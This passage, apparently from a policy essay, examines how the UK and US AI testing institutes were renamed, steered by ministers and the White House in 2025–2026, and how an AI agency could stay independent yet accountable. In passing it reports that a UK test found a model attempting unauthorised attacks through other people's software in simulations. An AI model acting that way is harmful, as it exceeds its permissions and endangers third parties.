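Setting an institute's remit is also different from controlling its findings. The Treasury sets the Bank of England's inflation target, but few people conclude that the Bank's forecasts are political. There is no public evidence that Kyle altered a test result or stopped staff from reporting one. The American administration intervened more in its institute's work by changing the words that partner scientists could use and planning to dismiss staff. The case that politicians interfered is therefore much stronger for the US institute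 than for the UK one.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises the British government for changing the institute's scope "by political rather than technical decision". This criticism seems mistaken, because no technical method can rank cyberattacks against discrimination, so an elected politician is the right person to choose between them. A better criticism is that Kyle gave Parliament so little say in the choice. He announced it at a security conference in Germany and wrote to the relevant committee ten days later.

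### Did little change but the label?

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, supports this reading for the UK. It suggests that the government wanted to match its language to its American ally's, and concludes that the institute's fundamental objectives did not change. The later research agenda, the larger staff and Summerfield's promotion fit this account.

The account leaves out bias, which the UK institute had covered in its published work and then dropped. It also fits the American case less well, because the US institute must now oppose foreign regulation, which is a new job even if its testers do much the same work as before.

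The titles of the international summits also changed, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. *Position* (2026) argues that all these changes, though each had its own cause, together moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. This is a persuasive description of how governments talked, but the UK AISI did more of this checking after it changed its name, including the Zero Energy test of late 2026.

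### Did ministers hide a political choice behind science?

The third reading is that ministers depoliticized decisions about AI risk further, by removing the contested social questions and presenting what remained as neutral security work. Kyle's speech is the best evidence for this. He decided that the institute should study hacking but not discrimination, then described its staff as scientists with no part in politics.

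Scientists can measure how a model treats two groups without deciding whether the difference is unfair, so Kyle's reason, that scientists should not decide what counts as bias, does not really support the decision. The career-advice experiment produced two sets of percentages, and a minister who thought the gap between them was harmless could have said so. Cyber tests need the same division between measuring and judging, so if the need to judge results is a reason to stop scientists from testing for bias, it is also a reason to stop them from testing models' hacking abilities.

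Kyle could make a better argument based on trust. Nearly everyone wants to prevent a pandemic, but people disagree sharply about what fair treatment requires. An institute that half the country regards as partisan will have a harder time getting people to listen when it warns of a dangerous model. Majone's rule, which leaves distributional questions to elected politicians, supports the same conclusion. But the rule requires politicians to address those questions themselves, and they would still need somebody to supply the measurements.

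By the four tests for depoliticization, the British renaming looks most like the fiscal rules. The minister kept the decision and the institute gained no protection from him, but he described the result in technical language. The renaming did not reduce dispute at first, because newspapers and campaigners responded by defending a research programme that few people had heard of. The comparison fits Lutnick's announcement less well. "Demonstrable risks" is a technical phrase, but the commerce secretary also accused an earlier government of censorship, which made the politics plain.

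British AI policy still covers bias. A minister who was asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding powers told the House of Lords that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, under rules that include equality law. People who suffer discrimination may therefore have a legal remedy once a product is on the market. But the institute, which can examine some models before their release, no longer has instructions to look for bias.

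## What happened when the White House took control of US model testing in 2026?

The American institute was part of the Commerce Department, so it always answered to the President through a cabinet member. In 2026 White House officials began to deal with it more directly. By most accounts they influenced who ran it and what it published, and by the autumn they were arranging to supervise some of its staff. The administration explained little of this on the record, so several important claims come from anonymous officials.

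### A replaced director and a deleted notice

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the institute, then called CAISI. Within days it replaced Burns with Chris Fall. The department said it settled on someone else while Burns was still joining, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

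That motive is plausible. Earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it refused to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, as Gold recounts in the August CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*. But a government may also have ordinary reasons not to want a developer's former employee running the body that tests that developer's models.

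On 5 May CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A few days later the announcement disappeared from the institute's website. Gold's unnamed sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order President Trump planned to sign. The agreements seem to remain in place, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which is still online, describes one of them.

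### The June order and its classified threshold

Trump postponed the signing in May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and signed the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury Secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models.

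The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also jointly choose which partners get the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A developer can decline all of this, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

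The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR also noticed that only the signed version lists the Commerce Secretary among the officials to consult. The order does not mention CAISI, although the institute had been testing frontier models since 2024.

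Setting this threshold involves the same kind of value judgement as setting the EU's computing threshold. But the EU published its figure in a law, while a US intelligence official sets the American one through a classified process. The American threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking would fall below it even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

Secrecy has some justification. A published test would show hostile governments what American officials worry about, and a developer could train its model to stay just under a published threshold. The threshold also has little effect while it triggers only voluntary measures. It would matter much more if Congress or a later president attached duties to it.

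### Which publications stopped?

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put the order into effect. According to the summary of the Journal's report in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Gold's sources described broader restrictions, saying the White House had told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

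The institute still published some of its research, according to NIST's list of its work, although ABC News wrote in November that it had stopped.

| Kind of publication | Before the reported instruction | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of American models | Two joint tests with the UK AISI in late 2024, none listed since | None listed |
| Evaluations of Chinese models | DeepSeek (September 2025), Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025), DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (July 2026), GLM-5.3 (August or later) |
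| Findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship | Published | Reportedly missing from the latest evaluations |
| Guidance on methods | Published | Continued, with papers on handling incidents and measuring uplift |

CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the assessment on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Any complete halt therefore ended within six weeks of the Journal's report. Since then, CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models at least as often as before.

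The two joint tests in late 2024 covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and NIST lists nothing similar for American models from the following eighteen months. The instruction may have stopped reports that CAISI was planning, but there was no regular series for it to end.

Some of this difference has an innocent explanation. The Chinese models CAISI assessed are open-weight, so it has no company's secrets to protect, whereas American developers share unreleased models on condition of confidentiality.

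CAISI reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. Readers of these reports still learn where Chinese models fall short of American ones, but very little about the American models' own weaknesses.

Security concerns do not explain the missing work on propaganda as easily. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". In a letter on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, complained that the latest evaluations no longer covered this (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment is consistent with his complaint, as its key findings cover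 only capability, safeguards and security.

Americans can still read government tests of American models because Britain's AI Security Institute publishes them. In September, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models had. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their documents on their mid-2026 models, credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some that neither it nor the companies disclosed. It also had far fewer people to look for them than the British institute, with about 30 staff and $15 million for the year, a third of which came from a loan.

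### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Fable was the public version of Mythos, with extra safeguards, and Anthropic had released it that week. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality when they logged on, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

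The department used its power to control exports, better known for keeping advanced computer chips from foreign buyers. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June that they understood the order to be an "is informed" letter. The department uses such letters to tell one company that a particular product now needs an export licence, without making a general rule that others could read and comment on.

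The White House acted because Amazon researchers had reported something alarming that Fable 5 could do, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Senators later described what the researchers found as a narrow way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models, including some open-source ones, could do the same. PBS reported that many cybersecurity experts who had read the Amazon report thought the government had overreacted. An unnamed White House official defended the decision in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026): "Our number one priority is innovation but our hands were tied".

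The department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after discussions with the administration, and later released it widely.

The House members asked Lutnick for the information anyone would need to judge the decision: what evidence of danger the department had, whether other models could do the same thing, whether the department had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. They offered to hear secret material in a closed session. The department negotiated with Anthropic in private, so the public never learned how likely the department thought a serious attack was, or how it weighed that risk against the work people could not do without the models.

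CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. According to Transformer, the institute's tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest between people with access to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Transformer's account is partly reconstructed from other press reports, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also describes Bessent and Wiles as central figures and reports a clash between Bessent and Cairncross.

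The case also changes what "voluntary" means in the June order. Trump had ruled out compulsory licensing only under the powers in that part of the order, and ten days later his administration imposed a licence under an older law. Developers have a strong reason to volunteer for a review if they know that the Commerce Department can take a product offline in an afternoon.

### Moving the testers closer to the President

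Fall resigned on 20 July after three months as director. The department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026), although an unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

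On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and that companies would come to discuss it the next day. The official gave no details about its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Later that month Gold found that AI companies were still confused about which models the government would review.

On 29 September, the White House issued an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The institute then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), by 12 October.

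Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that outdoes the best human minds in almost every field. Trump considers it a more accurate name for today's technology: "It's not artificial, it's super". Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The new name did not by itself change what CAISSI tests. A legal definition could have more effect if Congress or the agencies later use it to decide which systems a rule covers.

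Technology executives signed a separate accord at about the same time, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. ABC News, apparently describing the same accord, reported that Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and that the administration had not explained how it would check on them.

The clearest move towards White House control came in October. Three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of its science office, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from the news site The Information. A Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the institute. If so, the White House was already involved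 around the time Burns lost the job. The November report that CAISSI staff were answering informally to a White House office is consistent with this plan, but it also depends on anonymous sources, two former officials.

| Event | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Change of director, April | Fall got the job | The White House removed Burns |
| Deleted announcement, May | The announcement disappeared | The White House asked for the deletion |
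| Pause in publishing, June | NIST's list of publications | The instruction, and who gave it |
| Export restriction, June | The restriction and the dates on which it eased | Which advisers pushed for it or against it |
| Fall's departure, July | Fall resigned | The job was always temporary |
| New reporting lines, autumn | No official announcement found | The planned move and the informal reporting |

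Several news organisations reported parts of this story using their own sources, and the Democrats and the Republican who wrote to the administration treated the reports of a pause in publishing as credible. The motives of the individuals involved are less certain, because officials who lose an internal argument have reason to describe the winners unkindly.

### Security and coordination

The administration's main reason for secrecy was security. The Journal reported that officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer had fixed the problem.

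This is a good reason to delay some findings and leave out some details, but a weaker one for publishing nothing about American models. The British institute regularly describes those models' dangerous abilities, and no one has shown that this has helped criminals.

The other reason was coordination. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out the President's AI policy was a "whole-of-government effort", and an unnamed official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the institute's leaders closer. The June events support this argument, since the people who took Fable 5 offline apparently paid little attention to the government's own testers. Moving the testers closer might give their evidence more weight, and some people ABC News interviewed thought it might also bring them more money. But if the White House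 really barred CAISI from meetings with other agencies, as Gold's sources said, it made coordination worse.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, was the critic most sympathetic to the White House. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios, Budd (2026) supported giving the NSA a role and agreed that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that published tests help other researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The later reports on Chinese models met part of this request.

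On 3 August five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) called the process opaque and unpredictable, though they accepted that the security concerns about Anthropic's models might have been real. They argued that customers who fear losing an American model without notice may choose a Chinese one, and noted that the share price of one Chinese AI company had roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons. The senators also wanted to know how a company could challenge a restriction, and asked Congress and the administration to write the process into law.

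These members of Congress mostly accepted political control and objected to its secrecy. None of them argued that independent experts should make the decisions instead of the President. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists came closer to that position when she told ABC News that the hope was to put nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge of policy.

### Political control without public scrutiny

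The four tests for depoliticization give different results for the threshold, the publications and the export restriction. The entries on publishing depend on the press reports being accurate.

| Decision | Contested decision transferred? | Recipient insulated? | Presented as technical? | Dispute or accountability shrank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Yes, to the NSA director | No | Yes | Outsiders cannot check the threshold |
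| What the institute publishes | Yes, but upwards, to the White House | No | Partly, as security | Dispute grew, but the public sees less |
| Restricting Anthropic's models | No, political appointees decided | No | Partly, as a necessity | Dispute grew, but Congress got little explanation |

The threshold comes closest to what critics of depoliticization fear, because an unelected official makes a contested judgement in the form of a measurement. But that official is the NSA director, a general in the President's chain of command whom Trump can replace. The public therefore gets neither the protection of an independent expert nor an open political debate.

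The official who said the administration's "hands were tied" over Fable 5 was using a tactic Flinders and Buller call preference-shaping. The department had a choice, since it eased the restriction for some users two weeks later and lifted it four days after that. Presenting that choice as a necessity makes it harder to ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

White House control has a serious democratic argument in its favor. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on military and intelligence uses of AI describes accountability as a chain of command running from the American people through their elected President. The same reasoning applies to testing. If an independent board had taken Fable 5 offline, angry customers would have had nobody to vote against. Because the administration did it, voters can punish the President's party, though not Trump, who cannot run for a third term.

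That line of accountability works only if voters can find out what the administration did and why. They could see that Fable 5 was no longer available, but the evidence against it, the terms for restoring it and the test results for rival American models all stayed private. It was also hard to tell who was in charge, because Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross, Kratsios and the NSA director all had some part in decisions about frontier models. In October Trump added another official when he made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar". The president is responsible for all of them, but a voter who wants to know whether the testers gave a warning, and who ignored it, needs a written record, which informal reporting may not leave.

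Americans also elect Congress, which had less control over these decisions than the White House. Thatcher and Stone Sweet's model of delegation has a single principal, but a US agency has at least two, and they can want different things. Congress passed the export law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, and the five senators argued that an administration using such delegated power must keep Congress fully informed. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, explaining which officials judge a model's risk and what standard they apply.

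## How can an AI agency be independent and still answer to elected representatives?

The five senators who asked which officials judge a model's risk, and by what standard, wanted the administration to account for itself. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

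Accountability mostly comes after a decision is made, so it is compatible with independence. Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee vote as they think best, but MPs can then question them about their votes. The governor must also write an open letter to the Chancellor when inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target. Similarly, a parliamentary committee could hold an AI institute to account by asking why it had published so little, without a minister controlling what it publishes.

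Bovens gives several reasons to want accountability, including democratic control of officials and helping institutions learn from mistakes. These aims can conflict. For example, testers who expect punishment for missing a danger may protect themselves by calling every model possibly dangerous, and ministers then learn nothing from their reports.

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf explained why citizens should accept decisions they dislike by distinguishing input legitimacy, which comes from following citizens' wishes, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Independent agencies rely mainly on output legitimacy. An AI institute cannot easily point to disasters that didn't happen, the way a central bank can point to low inflation. It can show that its process is open and fair, which Vivien Schmidt later called throughput legitimacy.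 But Schmidt warned that a good process does not make up for poor results or for ignoring what voters want.

### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker turned similar concerns into rules for legislators in *Unelected Power* (2018). Tucker would insulate an agency from politicians only if society has settled what it wants, the legislature can state the goal and monitor progress, and politicians would struggle to keep their promises if they held the power themselves. The agency should not have to make large choices about values or who gains and loses. Tucker also wants outside experts who can check the agency's work and a legislature with the capacity to oversee it.

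The table applies the main conditions to the three activities that the debate about AI often confuses. Tucker did not make these judgements.

| Condition | Measuring what a model can do | Judging how much risk is acceptable | Deciding on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled purpose | Mostly | No | Only for extreme dangers |
| Goal that others can monitor | Partly | No | Only if a law sets a clear line |
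| Politicians are tempted to break promises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No large choices about values or distribution | Mostly, once someone has chosen the dangers to test | No | Seldom |

Measurement is the task best suited to an independent agency. A minister who promises to publish every test result may later be tempted to withhold one that embarrasses a company about to build a data centre in the country. British governments faced a similar temptation with official statistics. In 2007 Parliament passed a law that moved the national statistics office from ministers' control to a board that reports to Parliament.

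Legislators could also monitor a testing body more closely by asking it for forecasts. Suppose it gives each of 50 safeguards a 20% chance of failing within six months. If the forecasts are accurate, about 10 should fail. If 25 do, the testers were far too confident in the safeguards. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Here the score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 the body would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. The method works for frequent, small failures, but it could not show whether an estimate of the risk of a catastrophe was right.

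Judging acceptable risk fails most of Tucker's conditions, because citizens disagree about it and some people lose more than others. Deciding on a release meets more of them, since an agency could apply a limit set by a legislature, but withdrawing a product that millions of people use for work would still create many losers. The conditions therefore favour giving the most independence to the testers and leaving the judgement about risk to politicians. The American arrangements of 2026 were nearly the reverse. The White House reportedly restricted what the testers published, while an intelligence official set the threshold.

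### What Parliament can ask of the UK AISI

The UK AISI's staff are civil servants. Under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants who appear before a parliamentary committee speak for their ministers and under the ministers' direction. An MP who asks the institute's director whether a model was too dangerous to release may therefore hear the government's view instead of the director's own.

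Members of both Houses have asked about access to unreleased models, Anthropic's safeguards and the warning letter of November 2026. In Bovens's terms, Parliament gets some explanation and some debate, but it can impose few consequences. A committee can criticise the institute in a report, to which the government normally replies within two months, but it can't dismiss the director or order the institute to publish a test. The Business and Trade Committee waited almost two months just to confirm a meeting, which suggests that officials do not fear it much. The National Audit Office can examine whether the institute spends its money well, but by law it may not question the merits of the policy.

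Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and that November Kyle told a Financial Times conference that legislation would turn the institute into an arm's-length body. No such law has followed. By October 2025 ministers were telling the Lords that existing regulators should handle most AI systems, and in July 2026 the Prime Minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office without needing an Act of Parliament. The government now seems to have no firm public plan to establish the institute in law.

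An independent AI agency could be modeled on the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility. A 2011 Act gives the office complete discretion over how it performs its duties, and the Chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. The office may examine the effects of the government's policies but not of alternative ones, which keeps it out of the argument about what the government should do. Its chair can still face consequences when the office makes a mistake. Richard Hughes resigned as chair in December 2025 after the office accidentally let people read its budget forecast online before the Chancellor's speech.

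A similar law for the AISI could let MPs veto the appointment or dismissal of its director and give staff a right to publish, while leaving ministers to judge what risk is acceptable.

### *Slaughter* and *Cook*

The US Congress now has less freedom than the British Parliament to protect an agency. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but the only reason Trump gave was that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

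In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that limits on the President's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and the majority considered all of these tasks executive. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld such limits.

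The Court treated the central bank differently the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements. The Court voted five to four not to let him remove her while her lawsuit continued, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The majority held that a "cause" for dismissal had to imply unfitness for the post, and that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond.

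The majority in *Trump v. Cook* also upheld the governors' protection, because the Federal Reserve follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress had kept largely outside presidential control. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court reshapes independent agency removals, carves out Fed* (2026) quotes the Court's phrase, a "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls the ruling narrow. The order about Cook's job is narrow, but the reasoning is less so, and Justice Barrett dissented partly because the majority went on to settle the constitutional question.

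Economists usually defend central bank independence as a way to make policy commitments credible, and that argument might also apply to an AI regulator. The Court, however, based its exception for the central bank on history. A new AI agency could face the same temptations as a central bank and still not qualify for the exception, because no eighteenth-century institution did similar work.

### What kind of protected AI agency is still possible?

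A body that only advises has the best chance of being both independent and accountable to elected representatives. The U.S. Supreme Court did not overturn the idea that an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not be under the President's control. It also observed that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may just help Congress to legislate. Justice Thomas declined to join that passage, so only five justices signed it. The majority added that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work but may not "foist" them on the President.

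The safest place for a protected testing body is therefore in Congress, beside the Congressional Budget Office. There it would be safe from the President but would still depend on legislators, who set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The new body would also be further from the intelligence agencies, whose knowledge of foreign attackers helps testers choose realistic tests.

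A protected body inside the Commerce Department would have a weaker legal position, even if it only gave advice. Letting it compel a developer to hand over a model would weaken that position further, because the Court regards carrying out a law "against private parties" as an executive act. So in the United States, giving a tester the powers to depend less on companies would probably also increase its dependence on the President.

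The director might still get some protection from dismissal as an "inferior officer", one who works under a more senior official such as a cabinet secretary. Older rulings let Congress restrict the dismissal of some inferior officers, and the head of a small technical centre might count as one. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not explicitly address inferior officers. However, the new ruling makes the older precedents less secure.

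Congress can also set rules for how an agency works, whoever runs it. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for a vote, and supermajority voting as possible responses to the ruling. If a commission with three members from the President's party and two from the other had to have four votes to act, it would need support from both parties. That might suit a decision about publishing a threshold, but the delay could be disastrous during a cyberattack. Requirements to publish results or give written reasons don't depend on protecting anyone from dismissal, and they wouldn't delay action, at least if the agency could publish afterward.

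### The House bill

Some members of Congress want to establish the US institute in law without making it independent. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and four colleagues in the House introduced a bill to do this on 18 June 2026. A draft dated two days earlier, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keep it inside NIST and give it no power to regulate.

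The commerce secretary, acting through a NIST official, would appoint the director. The draft gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The director would publish a definition of the "covered frontier systems" that the centre evaluates, so outsiders could at least read and criticise it, unlike the classified threshold in Trump's June order. The director would also have a right to take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy, which would directly address the institute's reported exclusion from such meetings.

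The provisions on openness are weaker. The director "may" publish an evaluation but does not have to. The centre could not release a developer's information without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerns. Companies might share more under these protections, but a company could also disclose an embarrassing fact to the centre to keep regulators from using it. Congress would get a yearly report on the centre's budget, priorities and consultations. The law would lapse after five years, when Congress would have to debate the centre again.

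According to Transformer, codifying the institute in law should help insulate it from political influence. Codification would make the institute harder to abolish, but the draft would not have prevented Burns's dismissal. It also might not have stopped the plan, reported by Reuters, to move three senior officials to the White House.

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress provided for 2026 but about a quarter of the UK AISI's budget. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Transformer's sources blamed a procedural rule that limits such increases, which may explain the withdrawal.

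The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee vote as the bill's latest step. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. In February, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell revived a separate bipartisan bill that would authorise the institute to develop voluntary standards with industry (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026).

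### Auditors that the company does not choose

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, responds to *Slaughter* by proposing to move much of the testing outside government. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. Developers now either test their own models or choose the firm that does, according to the proposal, and a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

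An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) on 473 factories that had to pay for pollution audits. Half kept choosing their own auditors. The others were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and their factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the study can't show how much the random assignment contributed.

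Gujarat's auditors, however, had a legal pollution limit to check against, and every factory in the study needed an audit. A developer could stay out of an opt-in clearinghouse, and even accurate audits would not settle how dangerous a model is allowed to be. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan took a related approach in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). As Transformer describes it, the US institute would move out of NIST and license auditors. The largest developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

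### Lines drawn by legislatures

Elected representatives can also write the value judgement into law and leave others to apply it. California's legislature did part of this with its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage. In July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the broader draft. The act would require risk assessments, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of different state rules, so Congress would take some of these choices from state legislatures such as California's.

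A legislature that sets a strict rule in advance may later decide to make an exception, as the US Congress did with food additives. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. In 1977, after rats fed large amounts of the sweetener saccharin developed bladder tumours, the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban it. Diabetics and dieters protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the tumours depended on features of rats that people don't share, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

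This could be seen as a failure of commitment, since Congress abandoned its rule as soon as the effects were unwelcome. It also looks like democratic accountability working well, because the agency applied the law openly, the public could see the effects, and elected representatives changed their minds in a recorded vote. Legislators would need a similar way to set aside a threshold for AI, because the first model to cross it may be one that hospitals already rely on.

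Another bill from the same week would let the government of the day decide where to draw the line. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Such a power may be necessary in an emergency. But in the Fable 5 case the administration took a model offline under an older law, so a duty to explain such decisions afterwards seems more urgently needed.

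### Publication and citizens' assemblies

A duty to publish is the simplest of these reforms. A law could require an institute to release the results of every evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's launch, after removing details that would help attackers. A minister could delay publication only by telling the legislature in writing. People would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but a minister could not win the argument by keeping the evidence private. Testing agreements would have to allow for publication, since companies that cooperate voluntarily could refuse to share a model on those terms.

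Citizens' assemblies address the values more directly. Organisers choose people at random, adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population. Members then hear from experts on different sides, discuss the question and make recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and the next year voters approved the constitutional change to allow it by about two to one.

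Britain's NICE is a closer parallel, because it wanted public advice on the value judgements in technical decisions. From 2002 it consulted a Citizens Council of 30 people on questions such as whether a patient's age should affect access to treatment. In 2006 most members supported some exceptions for people in immediate danger of death, even where the treatment was poor value for money. NICE declined to adopt this as a separate rule. An assembly on AI could similarly consider how long to delay a useful model for a given reduction in risk. Because voters would not choose its members and could not remove them, its role should be to advise politicians rather than replace them.

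| Design | Who sets the values? | Who measures? | Who can overrule? |
|---|---|---|---|
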